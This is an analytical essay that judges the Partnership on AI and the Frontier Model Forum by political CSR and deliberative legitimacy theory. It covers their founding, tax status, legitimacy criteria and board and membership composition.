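# The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum judged as political-CSR institutions

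## The two bodies and the theory they are judged by

Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, both non-profits, to work out shared norms and practices for artificial intelligence. The Partnership, founded in 2016, admits charities, universities and media organisations as well as companies, while the Forum, founded in 2023, admits only companies that build the most capable AI models. Neither is a public regulator, but both write guidance on how AI companies ought to behave, and that behaviour affects people who never chose an AI product or the organisation advising its makers. Political corporate social responsibility (political CSR) is a theory of when such private rule-making is legitimate. Management scholars developed it from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

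### How the companies founded them

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. Some accounts count five founders because DeepMind belonged to Google. Parloff's *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016) described a planned ten-member board with one seat for each of the five. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprints the press release, in which the companies promised to conduct research, recommend best practices and publish their work under an open licence. They also promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, and said they did not intend the Partnership to lobby governments. Writing for DeepMind, Suleyman set a higher aim in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), which called for new models of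 "open collaboration and accountability" around AI.

Apple joined in January 2017, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*. Apple took a board seat as a sixth founding company, and the Partnership appointed six trustees from outside industry. According to IBTimes UK, they included Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. In an older version of its *About Us* page, the Partnership dates its growth into a multi-stakeholder body to these appointments. A multi-stakeholder initiative is a private governance body whose members include both companies and civil-society organisations (groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and advocacy charities). For its first four months, then, the Partnership's board had only company representatives, who announced its purpose before anyone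 else held a seat.

According to the older page, that purpose was to "study and formulate best practices on AI technologies", advance public understanding, provide an open platform for discussion, and encourage socially beneficial uses of AI. Among the journalists who covered the launch, Parloff thought the companies wanted, at least in part, to defuse public worry about AI, and Vanian described a group focused on spreading the message that AI can serve society. The companies could want both to reassure the public and to deliberate with it, but these aims conflict when the public's objections turn out to be good ones.

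Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), describes it as an "industry body", meaning an association whose only members are companies. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The founders listed four objectives: safety research, best practices, knowledge sharing with governments and others, and support for applications that address problems such as climate change and cancer.

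The Frontier Model Forum has since dropped the last of these. Its current *Our mission* page lists three "core mandates": to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to facilitate information-sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The Forum now concentrates on severe risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

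Google and Microsoft helped to found both organisations. They already belonged to the Partnership, where companies sat with civil society, when they helped to set up the Forum in 2023 with only companies as members. Their stated reason was that the Forum would draw on what its member firms know about building and running these systems. The joint announcement names the Partnership as a valuable effort that the Forum would look for ways to support.

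### A charity and a trade association

Both organisations are exempt from US federal income tax, but on different grounds. The Partnership states on its *Transparency and Governance* page that it is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the tax-code category that covers charities. The Forum states on its website that it is a 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues.

A charity must operate exclusively for the exempt purposes listed in the statute. According to the IRS, the US federal tax authority, it may not operate for the benefit of private interests or take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. In return, donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The IRS defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest. Trade associations are business leagues. A league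 should improve conditions across a whole line of business rather than perform services for individual persons. It may lobby to further its purpose without losing its exemption, although it may then have to tell members how much of their dues went on lobbying, or pay a tax on that amount. Neither kind of organisation may pass its earnings to private owners.

So the law requires the Partnership to serve something other than its corporate funders, and expects the Forum to serve the shared interest of an industry. These legal duties are decent evidence of each body's purpose, but rather weak evidence of its conduct. The rules don't oblige a charity to give a seat or a hearing to the people its work affects, and they don't stop a business league from doing something that benefits everybody, as the Forum claims to do.

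The Forum states that it does not lobby, though its legal form would allow it to. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby and quoted Mark Fagan, a lecturer on public policy at Harvard, who said that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. The disagreement is mostly about how to define lobbying. Both the Partnership and the Forum have said that they want to inform policymakers, and on Fagan's broad definition that may already count. The tax rules for charities define lobbying more narrowly, as attempting to influence legislation, and an organisation can brief officials about technical risks without doing that. The Forum's denial therefore doesn't show how much it influences policy.

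### Why private rule-making needs a justification

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that the only social responsibility of a company is to make a profit within the law and the ethical customs of its society. On this view, governments write the rules and companies obey them, so nobody needs to ask what entitles a company to act as it does. Andreas Georg Scherer and Guido Palazzo, the two management scholars most closely associated with political CSR, think this division of labour has broken down. Companies now operate across many countries, no world government regulates them, and national governments often cannot or will not act. Companies fill the gap by setting labour standards for their suppliers, running health programmes or writing codes of conduct for an entire trade.

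With two co-authors, they later defined political CSR in *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) as responsible business activities that turn companies into providers of public goods where public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to provide them. A public good, in the economist's sense, is one that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Scherer and colleagues distinguish political CSR from ordinary corporate political activity, in which a firm lobbies or donates to get rules that suit it.

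AI safety fits the definition fairly well. If shared safety practices make it less likely that someone uses a model to build a biological weapon, everyone benefits. The gap also exists, at least in the founders' view. In 2023 the four companies credited governments with important contributions but said more work on safety standards and evaluations was needed. Fagan gave Confino a reason to expect such a gap to last. The companies know how their systems work and what data went into them, and regulators, he said, "will always be behind".

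However, filling a gap gives a company power over people who did not elect it and cannot remove it. In *Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility*, lecture slides that summarise the theory, Scherer (2011) asks how anyone could justify such activity and tie it to democratic decision-making. Drawing on Habermas, he answers that a regulation can claim political legitimacy only if it could rest on a rational discourse among those it might affect. Legitimacy therefore depends on how people make the rule, and good intentions or results do not substitute for that.

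Scherer's model case is the Forest Stewardship Council. Governments at a 1992 United Nations conference failed to agree on standards for protecting the world's forests, so in 1993 a group of campaigning organisations and companies founded the Council to set standards themselves. Its highest decision-making body, the General Assembly, has separate chambers for environmental, social and economic members to balance their voting power. Independent bodies certify the timber. Scherer stresses that the companies joined with outsiders to create a new institution rather than inviting them into their own decision-making. This is a demanding comparison for the Partnership, where companies came first and others joined by invitation, and even more demanding for the Forum.

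Fagan starts from the same facts but assigns the responsibility differently. He told Confino that the policymaker, not the organisation, has the duty to prevent undue influence. That is reasonable where a government is about to legislate and can discount what it hears. Political CSR addresses cases where no policymaker stands between the company's rule and the people who live under it, so the company itself must justify the rule.

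Scherer and colleagues report objections that the theory exaggerates the effects of globalisation, overlooks the separate functions of business and politics in a modern society, and is heavily prescriptive, with little description. They accept some of this criticism. Their 2016 definition covers local and regional gaps as well as global ones, and they list the return of government regulation among the developments that earlier work neglected. The last concession matters most for AI, because the case for private rule-making weakens as governments introduce their own rules.

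### Agreement through reasons and the pursuit of fixed aims

Habermas distinguishes two ways people come to act together. In communicative action, they try to reach an understanding by giving reasons, and each is prepared to change position if someone else's reasons are better. In strategic action, each party has fixed its aims beforehand and treats the others as obstacles or means, using threats, incentives or persuasion to get what it wants.

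A company and a voice actors' union might discuss whether synthetic speech should carry a label. The discussion is communicative action if the company's negotiators accept the label because the actors convince them that listeners are entitled to know whether a person is speaking. It is strategic action if the negotiators remain unconvinced but accept the label because the actors offer to call off a boycott.

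Both conversations produce the same label, so nobody could tell from the finished rule which one took place. An outside observer needs evidence about the process, above all some sign that a participant changed position because of an argument.

Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, bring the distinction into business ethics as a contrast between deliberation and bargaining. In deliberation, participants exchange reasons and may change their positions because of a better argument. Companies also coordinate, meaning that they agree on joint action that serves interests they already hold. Coordination is strategic but not disreputable. When competitors warn one another about a method of attacking their systems, they are coordinating, and the public benefits. However, coordination cannot replace deliberation when the parties disagree about what the rules are for.

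A discourse that includes everyone affected and in which power has no influence has never taken place. Scherer concedes in the lecture that such an unlimited discourse is utopian, since it ignores a company's need to make a profit and stay competitive. He and Palazzo defend a version of the theory that draws on Habermas's later political philosophy and judges institutions by whether reasons can influence the rules people make in them. They add that some of the benefits of deliberation appear even under poor conditions. A body can therefore meet this standard to a greater or lesser degree, and it does not fail just because it falls short of the ideal.

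### Why usefulness and habit are not enough

Palazzo and Scherer take three kinds of legitimacy from the sociologist Mark Suchman. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because they expect to gain from it. It has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and can hardly imagine an alternative. It has moral legitimacy when people consciously judge that what it does is right, a judgement they form by giving and weighing reasons in public.

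Palazzo and Scherer argue for moral legitimacy by ruling out the two alternatives. Pragmatic legitimacy reaches only the groups that benefit, and lasts only as long as the benefit does. Cognitive legitimacy depends on shared values that most people never question, and they think this shared background is dissolving as traditions weaken, ways of life diverge and companies operate across cultures. Cognitive legitimacy can also vanish quickly. Their example is the relocation of American companies to offshore tax havens, which attracted little attention until the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it look unpatriotic. That leaves moral legitimacy, which a company cannot buy or engineer. Trying to do so through public relations may increase the indignation the company meant to calm.

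Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows. Someone who finds a chatbot useful has a pragmatic reason to let its makers set their own rules. Someone who assumes that engineers have always written the standards for their own machines accepts the arrangement out of habit. Neither reason applies to someone police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition system, who neither benefits from the technology nor takes it for granted. The arrangement therefore needs a justification that this person could accept.

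The reasoning combines two claims of unequal strength. The first is a prediction that companies relying on usefulness and habit will lose public acceptance. Palazzo and Scherer offer it as a thesis, with examples but no systematic test, and many companies seem to keep public acceptance just by being useful. The second is a moral claim that whoever holds power over others owes them a justification. It doesn't depend on the prediction, because a rule-making body that nobody protests against may still owe reasons to the people its rules affect. The moral claim is the one that matters for judging the Partnership and the Forum.

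It also explains why the theory favours input legitimacy, which concerns whether people make rules in a way that those affected have reason to accept. Output legitimacy concerns whether the rules solve the problem they were made for. Palazzo and Scherer call for a turn from output to input. A sceptic can reasonably object that if the problem is a biological weapon, most people would prefer an effective rule from a closed meeting to an ineffective one from an open meeting.

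Palazzo and Scherer acknowledge other difficulties. Activists often refuse to talk to companies because they expect corporate power to decide the outcome, and pressure rather than deliberation first put sweatshops on the public agenda. When a conflict concerns deeply held values, discussion may produce no agreement and can even make matters worse. A walkout by a civil-society group may therefore show that the forum was closed to argument, or that the group had no interest in a shared solution.

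### What each body claims for itself

The Partnership describes itself in terms close to Palazzo and Scherer's. On its current *About Us* page, it says it is "not a trade group or advocacy organization" and that its mission is to bring diverse voices together. In its founding *Tenets*, the members say that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, and they promise to try to respect the interests of everyone AI may affect. On its older website, the Partnership even committed to ensuring that key stakeholders have the knowledge and resources "to participate fully". On its *How We Work* page, it includes "those most harmed or at risk of harm from AI" among its participants.

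Lyons (2018), then the Partnership's executive director, made a similar claim to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, calling the Partnership a "unique and unprecedented multi-stakeholder body". In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Partnership calls itself a trusted source of guidance and accountability, and says it is building the world's first inclusive platform for responsible AI.

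These are claims to input legitimacy. Anyone who asks whether affected people take part in the Partnership, and whether their arguments change anything, is judging it by its own standards. So is anyone who asks whether its partners (the organisations it has admitted) adopt its advice, because the Partnership lists changes in their practice among the outcomes it wants. It does not claim the power to punish partners that ignore its advice. A critic who faults it for lacking that power is applying an outside standard, though that standard may still be the right one.

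The Forum claims much less. It offers technical expertise and public benefit, promises not to lobby, and does not claim to speak for the people AI affects. It is therefore open to judgment mainly on output legitimacy, which here means whether its practices make AI systems safer and whether its research adds to what is known. Because its third mandate names academia and civil society, it can also be judged on whether information reaches them.

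The Forum's founders also came closer to inviting that standard in 2023, when they announced an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and said they would consult civil society on the Forum's design. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page repeated the promise of an advisory board and named academia and civil society as sources of its members. The current version does not mention a board.

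For Palazzo and Scherer, an issue becomes political when the exercise of power causes public concern, whatever the organisation involved calls itself. That would be their answer to a defender of the Forum who objected that a trade association should be judged as one, and that nobody expects a committee of engineers to represent humanity. How far the answer applies depends on the reach of the Forum's work. The demand for public justification is modest while its guidance remains engineering advice among a handful of companies, but it grows if regulators or other developers come to treat that guidance as the measure of responsible conduct, because the member firms will then in effect have written rules for everyone else. Supporting the development of standards is already part of the Forum's first mandate.

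## How to test an industry-convened body for legitimacy

Input legitimacy and output legitimacy are too broad to check directly. *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) breaks them into seven criteria. Inclusion, procedural fairness, consensual orientation and transparency concern how a body makes its rules, while coverage, efficacy and enforcement concern what the rules achieve. Palazzo had earlier called for a turn from output to input legitimacy, but this list still includes criteria for results.

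### The seven criteria

Mena and Palazzo wrote about bodies that set rules across borders in fields such as forestry, clothing and mining. The table gives their definitions, slightly simplified, and adapts their questions and measures to AI.

| Criterion | Definition | Question for an AI body | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (input) | Involvement of those the issue affects in the body's structures and processes | Do people who live with the effects of AI systems take part, or only companies and experts? | Lists of directors and working-group members |
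| Procedural fairness (input) | Neutralisation of power differences in decision-making | Can civil-society members block a decision that the companies want? | Bylaws on votes, vetoes and the choice of directors |
| Consensual orientation (input) | A culture of cooperation and reasonable disagreement | Has a company changed its position because of another member's argument? | Minutes, successive drafts, accounts by current and former members |
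| Transparency (input) | Openness of structures, processes and results | Can an outsider learn how the body reached a recommendation and which companies follow it? | Published drafting procedure and compliance reports |
| Coverage (output) | Number of companies following the rules | What share of the companies that build or use the relevant systems follow the guidance? | Register of adopters, set against a list of the companies in the field |
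| Efficacy (output) | Fit of the rules to the issue | Would the harm shrink if every company complied? | The guidance itself, set against what independent experts ask for |
| Enforcement (output) | Practical implementation of the rules, and its verification | Who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks a rule? | Audit reports and a record of sanctions |

Inclusion depends more on who takes part than on how many do. Mena and Palazzo report that the EU Water Initiative, which aimed to improve the water supply in sub-Saharan Africa, involved European participants but too few African ones. An AI body would repeat the mistake if it invited a dozen universities to write guidance on police face recognition but nobody from the neighbourhoods where police use it.

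Procedural fairness is a separate criterion because a seat means little without influence. In the Kimberley Process, which deals with diamond mining, companies and civil society join the consultations, but only governments decide. The Ethical Trading Initiative gives trade unions, campaigning groups and companies equal numbers of directors. Even equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. The Forest Stewardship Council's balanced voting rules have not always given its different groups an equal say in practice.

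To test for consensual orientation, Mena and Palazzo propose counting how often the minutes show a participant changing position after hearing someone else's argument, as well as signs of cooperation such as the disclosure of confidential information. They don't require unanimity, which they think is unlikely among groups with conflicting aims. Disclosure is a poor measure for an industry body, though, because competitors also share secrets when they are merely coordinating.

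Mena and Palazzo describe coverage in one place as the number of companies a rule binds and in another as the number that follow it. The second, stricter definition is better for AI because a company can publicly endorse guidance and then ignore it. Mena and Palazzo also suggest measuring the share of an industry's production that the rules cover. This matters when a few companies build most of the widely used systems, because a long list of small signatories may account for very little of the technology in use.

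A rule can lack efficacy because it requires too little, or because it solves one problem and creates another. Large companies may favour standards that small competitors cannot afford to meet, so a demanding safety rule is not necessarily a good one.

The main test of enforcement is who monitors compliance. Companies may report on themselves, which lets them cheat. The body that wrote the rules may do this instead, or a paid outside audit firm may. Mena and Palazzo expect compliance to be highest when independent civil-society or government organisations do the monitoring, since they have the least reason to overlook a breach.

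### Whether a strong score can offset a weak one

A judge could score each criterion from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the body does nothing to meet the criterion, 1 means it has made a start, 2 means it meets the criterion with clear gaps, and 3 means it fully meets the criterion.

A hypothetical council has written a code on synthetic voices. Actors' unions, disability groups and companies hold equal votes on its board, so it scores 3 for both inclusion and procedural fairness. Members usually argue in good faith (2), and the council publishes most of its papers (2). No company follows the code (0), it covers only a small part of the problem (1), and nobody checks compliance (0).

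The voice council's scores total 11, for a mean of 1.6, just above the middle of the scale. A rival council that scores 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 has the same mean, but only the rival has changed how any company behaves. Many companies follow its code, and someone checks at least occasionally. Separate means for input and output are more informative. The voice council averages 2.5 on input and 0.3 on output, while the rival averages 1.5 and 1.7.

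The overall mean is misleading because it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a zero on another. Coverage and efficacy combine more like numbers multiplied together. A code that no company follows has no direct effect on company conduct, however well its text fits the problem.

Mena and Palazzo, following the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, hold that a body needs both input and output legitimacy to be democratically legitimate. They find it hard to rank the criteria and suggest that the right weights may vary with the industry and the issue. The criteria can also conflict, because wider inclusion brings in more divergent views, which may lead to weaker rules or to a walkout, as when unions left the early talks on the Fair Labor Association's code.

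In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose three conditions for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution should avoid persistent serious injustice, deliver benefits that people could not otherwise get, and follow its declared procedures and goals. The more of these conditions it meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Each condition is also presumptively necessary, so an institution that fails one is illegitimate unless its defenders can show special circumstances. Such circumstances might exist if there were no workable alternative, doing without the institution would be grim, and there were reason to believe that it had the means and the will to correct the fault.

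*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets a stricter test for accountability. It requires a flow of information to outsiders, a competent forum for debate, and consequences. It rates AI governance arrangements on a four-level scale from "strong" to "failing", and an arrangement that wholly lacks any of the three requirements is rated "failing".

Under a sensible scoring rule, the judge reports input and output scores separately and calculates no overall mean. Within each side, a strong score can partly make up for a weak one, since a body that publishes its drafts at least gives people without a seat a chance to object. But nothing makes up for a zero, which rules out any claim that depends on that criterion. The voice council can therefore claim to be a fair place for discussion, but not to govern synthetic voices, because no company follows its code and the council could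 not verify a company's claim to do so.

Missing evidence should be scored as "unknown", not as zero. If a body keeps its minutes private, a judge cannot tell whether members changed their minds, so the judge should enter "unknown" for consensual orientation and lower the score for transparency. Buchanan and Keohane go further and argue that an institution should be presumed illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to assess it. That seems fair if the body has refused outsiders' requests, but less fair if nobody has asked.

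### Accepted in fact or deserving acceptance

People use "legitimate" in two senses. A body has descriptive legitimacy if people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance. A survey could establish only the first. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, rather than about public opinion.

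Gombert and Ruehle (2024), in *Beyond Black and White*, examined the twenty most-cited relevant articles on the legitimacy of multi-stakeholder initiatives and judged that ten never make clear which sense of legitimacy they mean. They also criticise Mena and Palazzo for defining legitimacy as a shared belief and input legitimacy as the extent to which people perceive rules as justified, but output legitimacy by whether the rules actually solve the problem. A judge who applies the seven criteria without noticing this inconsistency may add a measure of reputation to a measure of results.

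Their remedy is to choose the sense for each criterion by asking which one a researcher can measure, which one fits the underlying theory, and whether it would be worse for a body to seem to meet the criterion when it doesn't or to meet it without getting the credit. They work through three of the seven criteria using Habermas's theory.

They use the normative sense of transparency, which is whether a body is in fact open, not whether people believe it is. The public often cannot tell when a body is withholding information, so a reputation for openness proves little. A secretive body that people believe is open is worse than an open one that they distrust.

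They use the descriptive sense for consensual orientation because the criterion concerns participants' intentions, which nobody can observe directly. A company may feign cooperation to improve its bargaining position. They argue that participants' beliefs about whether the others are deliberating are better evidence, because those beliefs affect how participants themselves behave. This is a fair objection to simply counting concessions in the minutes, but it goes a little too far. A concession is hard to fake when a company gives up something valuable after losing an argument, with no apparent threat or reward. The answers also depend on which participants a researcher asks. Company delegates have reasons to describe the talks as open-minded, so the accounts of civil-society members, including those who left, deserve particular attention.

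They judge inclusion in both senses. Whether the relevant groups have seats is a matter of fact, but an organisation with a seat may represent its supposed constituents badly, so it also matters whether those people feel included.

The same reasoning suggests using the normative sense of legitimacy to judge coverage, efficacy and enforcement, because whether companies follow a rule does not depend on whether the public thinks they do. Procedural fairness is also largely a matter of fact, although members can report pressures that the bylaws don't mention.

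Acceptance still matters in practice. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could provoke a political crisis if the public did not recognise anyone's right to control it. He observes that social media companies enormously widened access to speech and still faced a revolt over why a few firms should set the terms. But acceptance cannot be the final test of a private rule-maker, because a publicity campaign can win acceptance without justifying the rule-maker's power. Gombert and Ruehle warn that if the people assessing these bodies reward perceived legitimacy, those running them may work on perceptions instead of the problem.

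### Compared with what

The same scores can support different verdicts, depending on the standard. Every real institution fails when measured against Habermas's ideal discourse. Mena and Palazzo treat that ideal as something a body should develop towards, and legitimacy as a process of constant improvement. The ideal helps critics identify what a body lacks, but it is less useful for deciding whether to join, fund or trust one, since it would rule out all of them. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that people who withhold support from every imperfect institution also lose the means of making the world more just.

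A more practical test is to compare the body with the best of its kind. Mena and Palazzo compare the Forest Stewardship Council with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American Forest & Paper Association set up as a rival. In the Initiative's early years, companies monitored themselves and sent their compliance reports privately to the association. After campaigning groups attacked this arrangement, the Initiative began to accredit independent certifiers and, from 2010, required companies to disclose their audit results. After about ten years it nearly matched the Council on input legitimacy. It remained behind on output legitimacy, with 72 million hectares of certified forest in early 2011 against the Council's 131 million, and independent monitoring was still optional.

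The comparison shows that a body convened by industry can change its character, and that critics can make more specific demands when they can point to a credible rival. However, a body's defenders can choose a flattering comparison. An AI association will look open next to a cartel and closed next to the Forest Stewardship Council, so evaluators should explain why the two bodies are comparable. Both should face similar problems and have similar power over their members.

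The most lenient test compares an industry-convened body with having no body at all. For Buchanan and Keohane, a global institution is justified mainly by providing benefits people couldn't get without it. They treat this as a minimum, and think an institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the institution. If an AI body had never existed, companies might have done nothing, in which case the body looks valuable. But a legislature might also have acted sooner because nobody could tell it that the industry was already handling the matter, in which case the body looks harmful.

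The voice council falls far short of the ideal on output, and compares badly with the Forest Stewardship Council for the same reason. It is probably better than having no council, because unions and companies at least understand each other's positions. These verdicts can all be true, so anyone who calls a body legitimate or illegitimate should name the standard they are using. For an overall judgement, the best comparable body is usually the right standard. Improving on having no body at all is the minimum, and the ideal is a guide to reform. A body can also be checked against its own promises, since a large gap between what it promised and what it did counts against it by any standard.

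### The objection that a technical association claims no public authority

When engineers from several companies agree on test methods, they are not making law, so it can seem absurd to ask whether they gave the public a vote.

This objection has support from the scholars who designed the tests. Buchanan and Keohane say that legitimacy is not at issue for a rule about which side of the road to drive on, because its only function is coordination and people are unlikely to disagree about the choice. Mena and Palazzo apply their criteria only to bodies that set rules. They exclude learning platforms, such as the United Nations Global Compact, where organisations merely exchange experience. They also define a multi-stakeholder initiative as cooperation between at least two of three groups (governments, companies and civil society), so applying their test to a companies-only association goes beyond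 its original purpose.

The exemption is narrower than it looks. Mena and Palazzo count recommendations and guidelines as rules when a body expects companies to respect them. A common format for reporting security flaws resembles the rule of the road, since everyone gains from having one and few people care about its details. But a common threshold for how much help with biology a model may give its users affects groups with different interests. Vaccine researchers lose if it is too strict, the public is in danger if it is too lax, and the companies' commercial interests may not coincide with either. People can therefore disagree about how much risk the threshold should allow, even if it is called technical.

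*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that the democratic legitimacy of AI rules may depend heavily on which kind of body adopts them and what entitles it to do so. The fairest response to the objection is to apply the test to each output separately. A shared file format needs to work, and companies need to adopt it. Guidance that affects who bears a risk should be tested against all seven criteria, even if the engineers who wrote it also wrote the file format.

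### The objection that private deliberation is not democracy

Other critics think the seven criteria ask for too little. In *Accountable to Whom?*, Moriarty and Hussain (2018) argue that companies in a democracy should answer to the reasoning of the people they affect, but the deliberative theory makes companies authorities that can hold others to account. Moriarty and Hussain would exclude companies from policymaking and admit only politically representative organisations, such as political campaigning groups that meet certain standards. People join a campaigning group because they share its aims, but they take a job or buy shares for other reasons, so a company cannot claim to represent its employees or shareholders politically.

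The civil-society participants don't have a mandate from voters either. *Democratising AI* (2023), which gives the Partnership on AI as an example of a multi-stakeholder body, warns that people who take part in participatory governance are generally self-selected, so what they produce may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) extends the criticism to AI companies that publish the principles behind their models, arguing that publication makes the principles visible but nobody outside the company authorised them. Abiri likewise argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can justify how Meta moderates speech but not why Meta should have that power.

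One reply is that democratic authorisation exists to justify coercion. A state can fine or imprison people who reject its laws, and Habermas ties the need for democratic lawmaking to this coercive force. A voluntary body can enforce its rules only through reputation, and any company can leave. Excluding companies could also be self-defeating, since they could set up rival bodies with weaker rules. Mena and Palazzo count more than fifty competing forest certification schemes. Buchanan and Keohane argue that nobody can hold global institutions to a state's democratic standards, because there is no worldwide electorate or political structure to authorise them.

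The argument from coercion holds for the companies, which can leave, but not for people whose job applications an AI system screens, because they cannot opt out of the standard its maker follows. The argument also weakens as a body becomes more effective. The voice council needs little authorisation only because its code binds nobody, which is also why it achieves little.

High scores on the seven criteria can therefore show that a private body uses its influence responsibly, but only public institutions can give it the right to make rules for the public. Abiri proposes to supply that authority by subjecting private rulebooks to public law and giving affected people ways to contest them. Mena and Palazzo describe a modest precedent, in which the elected governments of Denmark and Sweden required their state-owned companies to follow sustainability reporting principles written by the Global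 Reporting Initiative, a private body.

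## Who belongs, who governs and who pays

Public records show who the members are, who sits on the board and where the money comes from, which is much of the information needed to judge inclusion and procedural fairness. The Partnership on AI had 142 partners in mid-2026, according to its *Our Partners* page, while the Frontier Model Forum had six member firms. The Partnership is clearly broader, but the number of partners is a poor guide to who has influence over it.

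### Who the partners are

The Partnership on AI thanked 141 partners by name in its 2025 annual report. The table sorts them by what each organisation mainly does, not by who funds it. Each printed name counts once. A centre inside a university counts as a university, and any business that sells goods or services counts as a company, whether or not it builds AI.

| Type | Partners | Share | Examples |
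|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | 18% | Apple, OpenAI, JPMorganChase |
| Business associations and networks | 7 | 5% | Impact AI, North American Broadcasters Association |
| Universities and their centres | 26 | 18% | Oxford Internet Institute, MIT Media Lab |
| Other research institutes and think tanks | 23 | 16% | Ada Lovelace Institute, Chatham House |
| Rights and advocacy groups | 17 | 12% | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Article 19, GLAAD |
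| Unions and worker groups | 1 | 1% | United for Respect |
| Foundations | 8 | 6% | Ford Foundation, Google.org |
| Public bodies | 6 | 4% | UNICEF, BBC, Korea AI Safety Institute |
| Other non-profits | 28 | 20% | Associated Press, Wikimedia Foundation, Association for Computing Machinery |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Google appears three times, as Google, DeepMind and Google.org. Google.org and the MetLife Foundation count as foundations here, although each is the giving arm of a company. The Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute count as advocacy groups, but Mozilla also makes grants and AI Now also does research. Concordia AI counts as a research institute, although it calls itself a social enterprise and advises AI companies. Counting Concordia, the two company foundations and the business associations as business would raise the business share to about a quarter,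 so companies are a minority of the partners on any reasonable reading.

The business associations need a category of their own because their legal form reveals little about whom they represent. Impact AI, a French group, has more than 100 member companies and organisations, as the Partnership on AI noted when it admitted the group. AI Forum, the New Zealand partner, has 255 members, according to its *Members Update* (2025). Government bodies, academic institutions, individuals and non-governmental organisations together make up a quarter of them, and businesses presumably make up the rest.

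By headquarters, 91 of the 141 partners (65%) are American, 17 are British, 10 are Asian, 8 are Canadian and 7 come from elsewhere in Europe. Australia and New Zealand have two between them, Africa has two and Latin America has one. The remaining three are United Nations agencies. A few of these classifications are judgement calls. Resaro, a testing company based in both Singapore and Europe, counts as Asian, and A&O Shearman, a law firm formed from a British and an American one, counts as British. The Partnership's own figure is 17 countries. Recruitment is becoming a little less American, since about half of one group of ten partners welcomed in 2025 came from other countries, including China and South Korea.

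Which groups are missing from the Partnership's list of partners matters more than each group's share of it. The Partnership runs a programme on AI and labour, yet the list includes no trade union, and the only worker group is United for Respect, which organises retail employees in the United States. Sama, a company that employs people to label data for AI systems, is a partner, but no organisation of data labellers is. The list also has no association of tenants, patients, benefit claimants or asylum seekers, all of whom may be subject to decisions made with the help of AI. The ACLU might advocate for someone arrested because of a faulty face-recognition system. That advocacy is valuable, but the ACLU answers to its own members and not to people in that position.

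The Partnership acknowledged the general problem in the same annual report, writing that people affected by AI "are left out of critical conversations", and it has published guidance on how companies should involve them. Its partners include disability, child-protection and LGBTQ organisations. On the scale from 0 to 3, the Partnership seems to narrowly merit a 2 for inclusion, because it involves many organisations that speak for affected people, although those people run very few of them.

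### What a partner can do, and what a director can do

Any company or organisation can apply to join the Partnership at any time, and for-profit partners make a charitable contribution each year. The board must approve every application, so its directors, about half of them from companies, have a say over which critics get in. The presence of the ACLU and the AI Now Institute suggests that the directors have not used this power to keep the industry's critics out, although some rights groups have since chosen to leave.

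Partners may attend meetings, help staff write guidance, join a programme's steering committee, apply the recommendations in their own organisations and help educate policymakers. The Partnership's list of these activities does not include voting on recommendations or electing directors. Members of the Forest Stewardship Council, by contrast, vote in its General Assembly.

Formal power lies with the board. According to the Partnership on AI's governance statement, the bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit seats, as the founders had promised. Google and DeepMind shared one company seat, which alternated between them every year.

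About five years after the Partnership on AI was founded, its board changed the rules. *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, the Partnership's announcement, set out a plan to grow to 18 directors over three years. It also opened the company seats to businesses other than the founders. This was a real improvement, because until then six companies had held half of the board by right. But the announcement guarantees only a "multistakeholder balance" between for-profit entities and "public benefit entities", which include non-profit, public and academic organisations, and it gives no ratio. Balance may well mean equality, and the governance statement still describes an equal split, but the older wording would make it easier for an outsider to hold the Partnership to that split.

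ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a compilation of the Partnership's tax filings, shows how the rule worked in practice. It lists fifteen unpaid directors for 2023. Seven worked for Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, so the companies had slightly less than half the seats. Intel was not a founder and could not have held its seat under the old rule. The other directors came mostly from universities, philanthropy, the media and rights groups.

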